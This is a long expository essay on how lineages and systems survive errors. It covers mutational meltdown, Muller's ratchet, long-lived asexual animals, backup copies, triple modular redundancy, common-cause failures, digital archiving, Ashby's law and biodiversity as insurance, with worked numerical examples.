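The haploid yeast collapsed within a few divisions, so its failure could be observed directly. Nearer the threshold, a population can thrive for a long time and still be on its way to extinction. In *Error-induced extinction in a multi-type critical birth–death process*, Brunet Guasch, Krapivsky and Antal (2024) modelled cells that divide and mutate at equal rates and die once they have a certain number of mutations. Such a population at first grows exponentially, yet it is certain to die out. If the first mutation kills, the chance that any cells are left after time *t* falls roughly as 1/*t*, so it halves when the elapsed time doubles. If only the fourth kills, the chance falls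 as 1/*t*^(1/8), so the elapsed time must increase 256-fold for it to halve.

### Muller's ratchet

Mutations that do only slight harm can also destroy a lineage, even if its mutation rate is well below the level that killed the yeast. Suppose a population reproduces without sex, and a few individuals carry no harmful mutations. By chance, those few may all die or have only mutated offspring. Mutations that reverse earlier ones are rare, so the population can't easily regain a genome free of harmful mutations. The least mutated individuals now carry one harmful mutation, until they too are lost by chance. This process is called Muller's ratchet because it moves in only one direction.

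How fast it turns depends on how many individuals are in the best class. In a population of *N*, with *U* harmful mutations per genome per generation and each mutation reducing reproduction by a fraction *d*, the best class has about

N exp[−U(1 − d)/d]

members. For a million individuals with *U* = 0.1, that is about 50 if each mutation does 1% harm, but only 0.002 if each does 0.5% harm. The milder mutations leave no best class at all, because selection removes them so slowly that they pile up.

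Lansch-Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022) followed this process to extinction in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*. Mutations first build up until the class with the fewest mutations disappears. The ratchet then turns at a steady rate while the population stays at full size. Eventually the average individual has so many mutations that it leaves less than one surviving offspring. If individuals initially leave two surviving offspring and each mutation reduces that number by 0.5%, this happens at about 138 mutations. The population then shrinks as mutations keep accumulating, which is called mutational meltdown.

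In their model, which covers high mutation rates, the time to extinction rises only with the logarithm of the maximum population size, so doubling that size adds only a little time. Doubling the mutation rate cuts the time to slightly less than half. Size helps much more in Lake and Ro's memories, where a modestly larger grid lasts enormously longer. The cells of those memories keep comparing their contents, but asexual lineages never exchange genes, so a good gene in one can't repair a bad one in another.

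With sex, two parents with different harmful mutations can have a child with neither, which restores the best class and stops the ratchet. This is the main argument for the strong claim, quoted earlier from the Finnish course page, that a species needs sexual reproduction to survive hundreds or thousands of generations. Sex may also help against parasites, which do well in genetically uniform hosts. The family tree of animals gives the claim some support. All-female species have arisen in nine families of lizards and snakes but make up less than 1% of the species in that group, and the known asexual vertebrates all seem to be young. This is good evidence that sex helps, but a few old asexual lineages would show that it isn't necessary.

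### Animals that have lasted without sex

One of the best candidates is *Oppiella nova*, a tiny soil mite. An earlier genetic study estimated that its lineages separated 6 to 16 million years ago. Even if a generation took five years, that would be more than a million generations.

The absence of males is weak evidence of asexuality, because rare sex is easy to miss. *Haplotype divergence supports long-term asexuality in the oribatid mite Oppiella nova* (Brandt, Tran Van and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for positive evidence in the mite's genes. An animal with two sets of chromosomes has two copies of most genes. Sex keeps mixing these copies through the population, but without sex both are inherited together and slowly accumulate different mutations. Eventually, the two copies inside one mite should differ more from each other than either does from its counterpart in a mite from another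 forest. Biologists call this the Meselson effect.

The team compared nine *O. nova* mites from three sites in Germany with nine mites of a related sexual species. Seven of the nine *O. nova* had enough variation between their two sets of genes to be tested. In 115 of 223 stretches of their genome, the family tree looked more like the one expected without sex. The same was true of only 6 of 268 stretches in the sexual species. In *O. nova*, the two versions of a stretch had also branched in parallel more often than chance would explain. An ancient cross between two species could have produced the different versions, but not their later parallel branching.

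This is strong evidence that *O. nova* went without ordinary sex for a long time, but it does not establish how long. Nobody has measured mutation rates in mites, so the team could not check the earlier date. They also could not rule out some unusual form of gene exchange in the parts of the genome that lacked the pattern. Asexual oribatid mites also seem to be in good genetic health. They have accumulated fewer slightly harmful mutations than their sexual relatives, possibly because their populations are very large.

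Bdelloid rotifers are a more famous and more disputed case. These microscopic animals live in fresh water and damp habitats on land, and they appear to have gone without males for tens of millions of years while splitting into hundreds of species. Naturalists have watched them for centuries without finding a male. But later studies refuted the first genetic evidence for their asexuality or found other explanations for it, and some researchers now think that bdelloids exchange genes undetected. Nowell, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of transposable elements in bdelloid rotifers*, reply that these proposals require either mechanisms unknown in other animals or sex frequent enough that somebody should have seen a male, though they still regard the question as open.

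Nowell and colleagues tested bdelloids in another way, using transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome and usually do harm. They found active elements in amounts within the range of sexual species, although in theory an asexual lineage should either fill up with them and die out or lose them entirely. They found no sign that hidden sex was spreading the elements, but bdelloids had unusually many genes for a defence system that silences them. So even if bdelloids have lasted without sex, they have had ways to limit genetic damage.

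The difference between rare sex and no sex matters a great deal. In *High Levels of Mitotic Gene Conversion Are Needed to Effectively Purge Deleterious Mutations*, Kopčak and Hartfield (2026) simulated populations with different amounts of sex and found that the number of harmful mutations stayed about the same as in fully sexual populations until roughly 95% of offspring came from asexual reproduction. So if even one bdelloid in twenty had two parents, the species could get most of the benefit of sex. The mite is the better counterexample because there is positive evidence that its two sets of genes have been separate for a long time.

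### Whether gene conversion can replace sex

Asexual animals may have another way to get rid of mutations. In gene conversion, a cell copies a stretch of DNA from one chromosome over the matching stretch of its partner. If one version is good and the other faulty, the cell ends up with either two good versions or two faulty ones. In Kopčak and Hartfield's model, these outcomes are equally likely. But selection removes individuals with two faulty versions more easily, because they have no good version to mask the damage.

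In Kopčak and Hartfield's simulations, mostly of 5,000 individuals, gene conversion began to purge harmful mutations strongly from asexual populations at a rate of about 4 × 10^−4 per site per generation. A tenth of that rate could prevent mutations from accumulating. Most estimates of the rate in nature lie between 10^−7 and 10^−5. Rice may have a rate of around 10^−2, but that estimate includes another kind of exchange between chromosomes. In the simulations, gene conversion purged mutations less effectively than frequent self-fertilisation, which affects the whole genome at once.

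High rates of conversion don't always last, either. In simulations where the rate started high and could evolve freely, it slowly fell, and so did the population's fitness. Kopčak and Hartfield suspect that once conversion has removed most of the harmful mutations, selection does little to keep the rate high. Frank makes a similar argument about error correction, but here the correction mechanism itself decays because it has already removed most of the errors.

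Gene conversion is therefore probably too rare in most species to replace sex, but biologists have estimated its rate in only a few species, and the simulations hint that lower rates may be enough in larger populations. *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate* (Müller, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that gene conversion had prevented the genes of the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces clonally, from decaying.

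Müller and colleagues studied a lineage in which decay seems to be under way. The whiptail lizard *Aspidoscelis tesselatus* consists only of females and descends from a single cross between two sexual species about 360,000 years ago. The researchers compared its genes with those of the parent species, measuring how quickly mutations that change proteins build up relative to silent ones. Only 102 of the 579 gene sequences showed a significant difference. In 84 of those 102, protein-changing mutations had built up faster in the asexual lizard, as Muller's ratchet predicts.

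A small population could produce the same pattern, however. In Müller and colleagues' simulations, the excess appeared when the asexual population was smaller than the sexual ones and disappeared when the populations were the same size. The data also cover only genes active in the liver. And selection was still acting, since some of the most important genes, including ones for copying DNA, showed signs of stronger selection than in the parent species.

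The lizard is still evidence against the strong claim about sex. Even if each generation took ten years, it would have lasted 36,000 generations, far more than the "hundreds or thousands" in the claim. It is weak evidence about survival over millions of years, because its mutations may still be accumulating towards a meltdown. For that length of time, the main evidence against the claim is the mite, and it depends on the mite's estimated age being right.

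### Why some errors have to get through

A lineage that copied its genes perfectly could use sex to reshuffle its existing variants, but it would never gain a new one or recover one it had lost. Sooner or later, it would meet a change that those variants couldn't handle. Adaptation therefore requires some copying errors, and in principle medicine can target them. Bull and colleagues describe drugs meant to lower a microbe's mutation rate so that it can't evolve resistance to other drugs.

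The best error rate depends on how fast conditions change. When the environment of *E. coli* bacteria changes, strains with high mutation rates have an advantage because they are more likely to produce a useful mutation. Once adapted, they keep accumulating harmful mutations and lose fitness, and strains with lower rates can replace them. Herr and colleagues describe mutation rates as rising and falling in such cycles.

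Error correction can also make adaptation easier, depending on what it corrects. McCourt's simulated networks had to evolve to carry out simple logical operations while noise flipped about 1% of their bits at each step. Most of them evolved error-correcting codes, although the simulation did not reward codes directly. Networks with codes were as likely to survive three mutations in a row as networks without codes were to survive one. The codes corrected errors in the networks' operation but not in their inherited instructions, so mutations still occurred, and fewer of them were lethal. Proofreading and mismatch repair correct the inherited instructions themselves, which protects a lineage but slows its adaptation.

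## Redundancy, repair and copies that fail together

A lineage can lose most of its members and carry on, because the survivors replace them. Backup copies can protect a document or a machine in the same way, as long as the survival of any one copy counts as survival. Eubanks points out that a surviving copy of an oil painting doesn't count as survival of the original.

### How many copies it takes to last forever

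Suppose each copy of a document independently has a chance *m* of disappearing each year, and at the end of the year someone replaces the missing copies from a survivor. The document disappears only if all *N* copies disappear in the same year, which has a probability of m^N. If *m* is 10%, three copies last a thousand years on average, and ten copies have a 99.99% chance of lasting a million years. But if *N* never changes, the yearly risk stays the same, so the document is certain to disappear eventually.

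Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked how fast the number of copies must grow to give the document some chance of lasting forever. If there are N(t) copies in year *t*, that chance is

(1 − m^N(1)) × (1 − m^N(2)) × (1 − m^N(3)) × …

As long as no single year is certain to be fatal, this product is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite sum. Sandberg and Armstrong let the number of copies grow as the logarithm of time to some base *a*. The risk in year *t* is then

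m^(log_a t) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/m)/ln(a),

and the sum is finite if *b* is greater than 1, which means that *a* must be smaller than 1/m.

If *m* is 10%, the base has to be below 10. With the square root of 10 as the base, the risk in year *t* is 1/t². A plan that starts with two copies in year 10 needs only 12 copies in year one million and 18 in year one billion, and the document has about a 90% chance of lasting forever. With a base of exactly 10, the risk in year *t* is 1/t, and those risks add up to infinity, so the document is certain to disappear eventually.

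In this model, logarithmic growth is necessary as well as sufficient if the number of copies never falls. Steadily shrinking risks add up to a finite total only if they shrink faster than 1/t. When *m* is 10%, the number of copies must therefore eventually exceed the base-10 logarithm of the document's age in years, which is 6 after a million years and 9 after a billion.

The laws of physics allow much faster growth than this. Sandberg and Armstrong note that copies need matter and can't spread faster than light, so their number can grow at most as the cube of time. The expansion of the universe is a problem for lasting forever, though not for lasting a million years, because in the very distant future it will put new material out of reach. Matter itself may also become too unstable by then to store anything.

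Eubanks's example adds copies faster, starting with one hard drive and adding another every year. Each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, and the data have a 28.9% chance of lasting forever. Nearly all the risk comes in the first five years, when the chance of losing the data is about 70%. Data that survive those years have a 97% chance of lasting forever.

### When the risk itself falls

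An object has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risks of failure add up to a finite total, and making more copies is only one way to achieve that. Suppose a single object has no risk of failing in its first year, a 1 in 4 risk in its second, 1 in 9 in its third, 1 in 16 in its fourth, and so on. It has a 50% chance of lasting forever. Spare copies are therefore not mathematically necessary even for lasting forever, though it is hard to think of a physical object whose risk falls so reliably.

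If the risk to each copy falls in proportion to t^(−α), a fixed number of copies is enough as long as it is greater than 1/α. With *N* copies, the risk of losing all of them in year *t* is proportional to t^(−αN), and these risks have a finite sum whenever αN is greater than 1. Sandberg and Armstrong consider the same case but conclude that the number of copies still has to grow logarithmically if α is between 0 and 1.

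The two answers differ because of how often someone replaces lost copies. Sandberg and Armstrong rescale time so that the risk per unit stays constant, so each successive unit covers more years. Their result holds if repairs also become rarer, with one round per rescaled unit, but not if someone replaces lost copies every year.

For example, suppose each copy's risk is 10% in the first year and then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so that α is ½. A single copy has an even chance of lasting about 16 years. Two copies will eventually fail, but have an even chance of lasting nearly 10^30 years. Three copies have a 99.7% chance of lasting forever. The third copy is therefore needed to last forever, but makes little difference to the chance of lasting a million years.

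### Being many or being smart

Eubanks distinguishes two strategies for survival, being many and being smart. Species survive by being many. They produce large numbers of varied individuals, some of which happen to suit whatever comes next. A single civilisation or machine has no copies, so it has to predict dangers well enough to avoid all of them, and its hazard will keep falling only if its predictions keep improving.

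Eubanks illustrates the difference with a game. On each turn, a player chooses to act or wait without knowing whether acting will be safe. Suppose acting is safe on every odd turn except 999, 2,997 and other odd multiples of 999. In a large and varied population, some players will happen to wait on turn 999, and their descendants can replace those that died. A lone player that has learned from 998 turns that odd turns are safe will die on turn 999, unless it has worked out a deeper rule from other evidence.

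Eubanks thinks that a system can last by being smart or by being many, but that being many is more robust, partly because a smart system can endanger itself. To last, it must be able to replace its own parts and revise its own rules, and one of those revisions might remove its drive to survive. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and it follows that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary self-modifying program will ever remove its drive to survive.

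Eubanks's argument shows that a guarantee of survival is hard to get, but not that failure is likely. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs, as Eubanks acknowledges. Eubanks also suggests lowering the estimated survival chances of every smart system by the probability that a random program stops, which nobody can compute. But a system carefully designed to last is not a random program, so that probability is a poor guide to its risk.

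Intelligence removes the need only for copies of the whole system. A single machine's memory and circuits are still made of fallible parts, so the theorems of Shannon and von Neumann apply to them.

### Three modules and a majority vote

Engineers often apply three-way majority voting to identical modules of a machine. If each module works with probability *r* and the vote never fails, the group works with probability

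3r² − 2r³,

as Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, explain. There is no gain if the modules work only 50% of the time, and modules that work 30% of the time give a group that works only 22% of the time.

Every module becomes unreliable over long periods, so tripling without repair can do harm. If each module fails at a constant rate λ, a single module lasts 1/λ on average. In a group of three, the first failure comes after 1/(3λ) on average and the second comes 1/(2λ) later, leaving no working majority for the vote. The group therefore lasts 5/(6λ) on average. *N-Modular Redundancy*, a set of engineering lecture notes, gives the same result. If λ is 0.1 per year, one module lasts 10 years on average and the group lasts about 8.

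The group is still better for a short job. Over one year, it has a 2.5% chance of failing, compared with 9.5% for a single module. But over 20 years, its chance of failing is 95%, compared with 86% for the single module.

Repair changes this completely. If μ is the repair rate, the mean life becomes

(5λ + μ)/(6λ²),

a standard formula that Cannon, Keller and colleagues, in *Modeling Common Cause Failures in Systems with Triple Modular Redundancy and Repair*, take as their starting point. When repairs take a week on average, μ is 52 per year, and the mean life rises from about 8 years to about 875. Some module still fails every three years or so, but the group goes down only if another fails before the repair is finished, which happens about once in 260 times.

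When repair is impossible, as in an early spacecraft, dividing the machine into modules and copying each one can help more than copying the whole machine. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer with a 37% chance of running for as long as its mean life. Tripling the whole computer lowers that chance to 31%. Dividing it into 60 modules, tripling each one and voting among the three copies raises the chance to 95%.

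That calculation assumes perfect voting circuits. If the voting circuits for each module work 99.9% of the time, the computer needs 67 modules to reach 95% reliability. Its reliability peaks at about 98.8%, with around 1,000 modules and six times as much equipment as the original computer. Dividing the computer further makes it less reliable, because the additional voting circuits cause more failures than they prevent.

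### Failures that reach every copy

All these calculations assume that failures are independent. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, say that this is rarely true of redundant parts, although a spare generally still reduces the risk. Cannon and colleagues add a common-cause failure to the three-module model: an event that defeats the vote by itself, at a rate of *C* times the failure rate of one module. The mean life becomes

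(5λ + Cλ + μ)/[(2 + C)(3 + C)λ² + Cλμ].

With λ at 0.1 per year, this gives the following results:

| Common-cause rate, as a share of one module's failure rate | Mean life with week-long repairs | Mean life with instant repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 875 years | unlimited |
| 1% | 467 years | 1,000 years |
| 5% | 163 years | 200 years |
| 10% | 90 years | 100 years |

A common-cause rate of 1% cuts the mean life almost in half, and a rate of 10% cuts it by nearly 90%. Faster repairs can't raise the mean life above 1/(Cλ), because a single event disables the modules before anyone can repair them.

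Extra copies can't overcome this limit either. Ten copies that each have a 10% yearly risk would last about 10 billion years on average if they failed independently. But if a disaster destroys all the copies once every thousand years on average, they would last only about a thousand years, and so would a hundred copies.

A risk that only some copies share is much easier to deal with than one they all share. Sandberg and Armstrong give an example in which a fraction of the copies always survive or fail together and the rest are independent. If that fraction is one half, about 22 copies are as safe as 12 independent ones. The number of copies still has to grow only logarithmically. But if a risk to all the copies never falls towards zero, they cannot last forever.

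Cannon and colleagues describe a test of shared failures in which engineers introduced more than 29 million faults, one at a time, into a tripled circuit on a programmable chip. Ideally, none of these faults would cause a failure, because the two unaffected copies would outvote the faulty one. The circuit failed 2,037 times, though it was still 51 times less sensitive to faults than the circuit without tripling. In another circuit, tripling reduced sensitivity about 730-fold, and a technique aimed at shared failures raised the improvement to about 11,000-fold, a rough figure because it rests on only three failures.

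Shared failures have also surprised the aviation industry. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how a Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the plane had dropped below the ash. In 1989, an engine on a DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems used to control the plane. In 1996, a guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large for it to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and shut down for the same reason.

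These accidents had different causes, so they call for different remedies. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures that one part causes in another, as on the DC-10, from failures with a common external cause, such as the ash. Moving the hydraulic lines further apart might have saved the DC-10, but separating the Ariane 5's computers would not have saved it, because they shared a software error.

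Shared failures also weaken the evidence that a system is safe. The US aviation regulator expects safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is far too rare to check by testing. Engineers instead multiply the failure rates of redundant parts. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, they calculate a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail. This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, and Downer argues that this assumption is itself very hard to test.

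Redundancy also depends on something to detect failures and switch to the spares, and that can fail too. In 1989, after one engine of a Boeing 737 failed near Kegworth in England, the pilot shut down the working one, and 47 people died. According to Downer, investigators suspected that someone had miswired the warning system, which had no backup. Downer argues that manufacturers can't solve this by duplicating the systems that manage spares, because the duplicates would need a system to manage them too, and so on without end.

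Sandberg and Armstrong accept this regress but think it can be manageable. In their scheme, several independent systems maintain the copies, a higher-level system replaces any that fail, and the number of levels grows very slowly. Other designs need no separate manager. Lyons and Vanderkulk triple the voting circuits along with the modules, so the next vote can correct one circuit's mistake, and in Toom's memory every cell is both a copy and a voter. Such designs remove one shared cause of failure, but they can't protect against an outside event that reaches every part.

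### Keeping data for a century

Digital archives are a good test of these ideas, because data is easy to copy and computers can check copies exactly. Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, asks what it would take to have a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte (10^15 bytes) for a century without an error. If bits flip independently, each bit must have a half-life (the time in which it has an even chance of flipping) of 8 × 10^17 years. This is about 60 million times the age of the universe.

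Real storage falls far short of this. In one test, the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 10^17 bytes to its storage systems and checked the data over six months. About 1.2 bytes in every billion were permanently corrupted without any error report. That implies a half-life of at most 200 million years, so the systems would have to be over a billion times better to meet the target.

Two independent copies could close that gap. Suppose each copy loses 1.2 bytes per billion every six months, and someone compares them at the same interval and always knows which version is right. Over a century, the expected number of bytes lost from both copies at once is about 0.3, and the petabyte has roughly a 75% chance of surviving without an error. The main difficulty is therefore keeping the copies independent and the checks reliable.

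Rosenthal gives good reasons to doubt that either is easy. Disk failures tend to cluster, and identical systems can share a software bug that damages the same data in each. Researchers found bugs that could lose data in all the storage software they examined. Operator error reportedly caused three-quarters of all data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years.

Damage can also stay hidden until someone looks for it. A 2006 model of long-term storage by Baker, Rosenthal and colleagues accounted for both hidden and correlated faults, and Rosenthal cites it as evidence that correlated failures make data loss much more likely. Frequent checks reduce the risk that hidden damage will ruin every copy. If two independent copies each suffer damage once every ten years on average, both will go bad between checks about once a century with yearly checks, and about once in 5,000 years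 with weekly ones.

Rosenthal also points out that nobody can confirm that an archive is good enough. One manufacturer advertised a storage system with a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years. Such figures come from models that typically assume failures are independent and software has no bugs. Testing the petabyte target directly would require watching a thousand petabytes for a year, and about five of them would show an error if the system barely met the target.

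Extra copies and checks also cost money. In 2007, keeping a petabyte on disk cost about $1.5 million a year. Rosenthal warns that the more an archive spends on reliability, the more likely it is to run out of money, and it would then lose all its copies at once.

Having no errors at all is a very strict target, however. At the rate CERN measured, a single copy that was never repaired would have about one wrong byte in four million after a century. If the errors were scattered evenly through a library of novels, most of the books would have no errors and the rest would still be readable. For paper archives, a modest number of copies can be enough. Rosenthal cites an estimate that between 3 and 31 copies of a journal would reduce the chance of losing it within a century to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, depending on how often individual copies disappear.

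### When extra safeguards do harm

Extra copies can be harmful rather than merely useless, as in the earlier cases where tripling unreliable modules or adding voting circuits backfired. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure.

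In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan sets out Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. Each new guard might be working for terrorists, and one insider can defeat all the other guards. Guards may also pay less attention if they expect their colleagues to deal with any problem. And managers who feel safer may take on more dangerous work.

Sagan compares the insider problem to adding engines to an aircraft. More engines make it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the plane. If each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of a fatal fire per flight, the risk of a crash is about 1.01% with one engine, 0.03% with two and 0.04% with four. Sandberg and Armstrong's theorem doesn't apply to cases like this because it assumes that the total risk approaches zero as the number of copies grows.

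Ghaffarzadegan built a computer model of a guard force to test Sagan's three reasons. When managers hired more guards without improving their ability to supervise them, infiltration increased and security fell. When supervision grew with the force, security reached the desired level. Inattention alone did not reduce security in the long run, but it made the insider problem worse because managers had to hire more people. Twelve guards did the work of only 8.4 attentive ones, and 20 did the work of 11. Taking on more dangerous work did not reduce security by itself either, but it left the site more exposed to other problems.

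These results show that Sagan's argument is consistent, but they are weak evidence about real guard forces. Ghaffarzadegan had little data and assumed the numbers for infiltration and inattention. Other specialists disagreed with Sagan about how much the problem matters. Yellman, for example, thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

Extra protection can also weaken the parts it protects, which Frank calls the paradox of robustness. Frank's main biological example is cancer, against which the body has several defences, including brakes on cell division and a mechanism that makes damaged cells kill themselves. If a species evolves another defence, a fault in an old one does less harm, so natural selection removes such faults less effectively. Over many generations the old defences may decay, and losing the new defence would then leave the species with more cancer than it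 had before that defence evolved.

Something similar happened with computer storage. Hard drives used to be expensive, partly because losing one could be a disaster. Once designers learned to spread data redundantly over many drives, they could choose cheaper ones that failed more often. In the three-module system, if repairs take a week and each module fails once in ten years, the group lasts about 875 years on average. With modules that fail once a year, the group lasts 9.5 years, slightly less than one of the original modules alone. If the redundancy were then removed, the remaining module would last only a year.

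Frank's argument doesn't imply that parts will always decay this far. Frank admits that convincing cases in biology are hard to find, because researchers would need to know when a new protection arose and then trace the decline of the older parts. Evolution usually can't throw out a design and start again with better parts, as engineers can, so a protection that began as merely helpful can become necessary.

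## Diversity as insurance against different shocks

The two guidance computers on the Ariane 5 failed together because they ran the same software. Premise 4, that spares fail together unless they differ, generalises from cases like this. But spares can differ in several ways, not all of which keep them from failing together.

Diversity of parts means that a system contains different kinds of thing, as a car contains an engine and brakes. This gives no protection by itself, because brakes can't replace an engine. Diversity of designs means that several things do the same job but are built differently, which helps only as far as it makes them respond differently to shocks. Premise 4 needs diversity of responses, which means that things doing the same job react differently to the same shock. *Combining field experiments and predictive models*, a study of plant mixtures for intensively managed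 pastures, applies this idea to grassland, where insurance against a shock such as grazing or a dry spell requires species that respond to it differently. A meadow with thirty species that all wither in the same drought has no insurance against drought.

### What Ashby's law requires

Ashby's law of requisite variety is the most general argument for variety. Suppose a regulator has to keep some quantity steady, such as body temperature. If it reacts the same way to two different disturbances, it gets two different outcomes, so each disturbance needs its own reaction. With 12 possible disturbances and three possible reactions, even a perfect regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below four.

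Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Here V is variety, which can be measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. E, D and R stand for the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's reactions. K is the variety that buffering removes without any reaction from the regulator, the way thick walls even out the temperature in a house.

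*W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls the law a very simple theorem with profound consequences, but people often infer more from it than it implies. A popular version omits K and requires a controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the counterexample of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. These two actions are normally enough for it to find food and escape many kinds of poison.

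The law doesn't require different parts either, because it concerns the number of different responses a system can make, and a single thermostat with a hundred heat settings can make a hundred. No finite set of responses could match unlimited disturbances, and a system that only has to survive can ignore the harmless ones. Both points count against Principia Cybernetica Web's recommendation to always maximise a system's internal variety because the possible disturbances are unlimited.

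### How insurance works

Ecologists have a more direct argument for diversity, called the insurance hypothesis: the more species an ecosystem has, the more likely some will keep it working when others fail. Yachi and Loreau (1999) put this into mathematical form in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*. Diversity can make output steadier and can also raise average output if the species that suit current conditions take over.

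The steadying effect follows from a standard formula. If *n* species each have an output with variance *v*, and the outputs of any two have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

v[r + (1 − r)/n].

For ten species, the variance is 0.10*v* if their outputs are unrelated and 0.55*v* if *r* is 0.5. In the second case, it stays above 0.5*v* however many species there are. Reducing it to 0.25*v* takes four species if *r* is 0 and 16 if *r* is 0.2, and is impossible if *r* is 0.25 or more. Yachi and Loreau found something similar for average output: the more the species' responses vary, the fewer species it takes before adding another makes no difference.

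Correlation matters even more for survival. Suppose outputs follow a bell curve, and an ecosystem collapses in any year when its species' average output falls below normal by more than twice the standard deviation of a single species' output. An ecosystem with one species would collapse about once every 44 years. With ten species, it would collapse about once every 290 years if the correlation between them were 0.5, and about once every 8 billion years if they were uncorrelated. No real meadow would last that long, because a common-cause failure, such as an ice sheet, would eventually kill all ten species.

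Loreau (2019) presents a fuller formula for how much a plant community's total biomass varies, and tests it on four long-term grassland experiments. In that formula, diversity steadies total biomass if species respond differently to the weather. It also does so if mixtures produce more biomass in total, because chance births and deaths matter less in a bigger community. Errors in measuring each species partly cancel out, so some of the apparent advantage of diverse plots can be a measurement artifact.

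### When more species make a system less stable

Species also eat and compete with one another, and every new species brings new interactions. In 1970 Gardner and Ashby simulated randomly connected systems with 4, 7 and 10 variables, and their results suggested that such systems suddenly become unstable when enough of the variables are connected. The ecologist May (1972) confirmed this mathematically for large systems.

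May's model has *S* species in equilibrium. After a small disturbance, each species on its own would return to its normal numbers at a rate *d*. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, and the strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Whether the disturbance dies away depends on the system's eigenvalues, which describe how fast different combinations of species grow or shrink. When *S* is large, the eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane with its centre at −*d* and a radius of σ√(SC). Every disturbance dies away if the whole disc lies to the left of zero, which means that

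σ√(SC) < d.

If *d* is 1, σ is 0.2 and *C* is 0.25, a system with more than 100 species is almost certainly unstable. The Allesina Lab, a theoretical ecology group, notes that this is hard to reconcile with the diversity of real ecosystems. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's paper as something of a polemic, a counterexample to the prevailing view that ecosystems are complex because complexity makes them stable.

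Several replies start from the fact that real ecosystems aren't random. Allesina and Tang (2012) studied predators and prey, where one species gains from each interaction and the other loses. These opposite effects squeeze the disc into a narrower ellipse, and if the strengths follow a bell curve, the limit in the example rises from 100 species to about 760. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, doesn't use random strengths. If each predator's gain exactly matches its prey's loss, their interaction doesn't affect stability, regardless of its strength or the number of species. Imbalances can cause instability only if they overwhelm the species' ability to regulate their own numbers.

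The effects between species can also change over time. Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues (2026) found in *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?* that this always raises May's limit, because a combination of species that has started to grow loses its advantage before it gets far. If the effects change about as fast as a species recovers, the limit in the example rises from 100 to about 230. Diversity in how fast components respond can help too. In the simulations from *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018), the largest stable systems would have been unstable if all their components had responded at the same speed.

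May's kind of stability is also stricter than persistence, since predators and prey can go through cycles of boom and decline indefinitely without either dying out (*Fragmentation is a diversity ratchet*, 2026). Kaneko, in *Chaos as a Source of Complexity and Diversity in Evolution*, describes simulated hosts and parasites whose numbers never settled down but stayed well above zero. But diversity can threaten persistence too. According to *Fragmentation is a diversity ratchet*, the chance that a randomly assembled ecosystem will persist falls exponentially with the number of species. New species build up until the system can no longer persist, and a wave of extinctions then removes many species, leaving an ecosystem that can.

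### Grassland experiments

Ecologists have tested the insurance hypothesis most thoroughly in grassland. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, David Tilman and colleagues sowed 168 plots in 1994 with between 1 and 16 species chosen at random. Over a decade, total growth was about 70% steadier from year to year in the 16-species plots than in the single-species plots, measured as average growth divided by its standard deviation. Individual species, however, fluctuated more in the diverse plots. Results on this point differ between experiments, and *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* reports effects of diversity on single populations ranging from negative to positive. In the Jena Experiment in Germany, which began in 2002 with up to 60 species per plot, Wagg and colleagues found that the steadying effect of diversity grew stronger over 17 years.

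In 2015 Isbell and colleagues combined 46 grassland experiments and found that in unusually wet or dry years, growth changed by about 50% in plots with one or two species and by about 25% in plots with 16 to 32. A year later, both kinds of plot had mostly recovered, and diversity did not consistently affect how quickly they recovered.

These experiments provide good evidence about cause and effect because the researchers chose how many species to sow. Outside experiments, the relationship between diversity and steady growth can look different. Tredennick, Adler and Adler modelled species that can coexist only because conditions fluctuate. In their model, places with more variable conditions have more species, so diversity is correlated with unsteady output even though it doesn't cause it. In 2023 Dee and colleagues applied statistical methods for causal inference to data from 43 grasslands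 in 11 countries and estimated that a 10% increase in the number of species reduced growth by 2.4%, whereas experiments usually find that more species means more growth. Their study measured how much the plants grew, not how steadily, but it is still a reason to be careful about applying results from sown plots to wild ones.

A few tolerant species may also provide as much insurance as many specialised ones. *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity* reports experiments in which communities of generalist bacteria, which can live in a wide range of conditions, were more productive and stable than communities of specialists.

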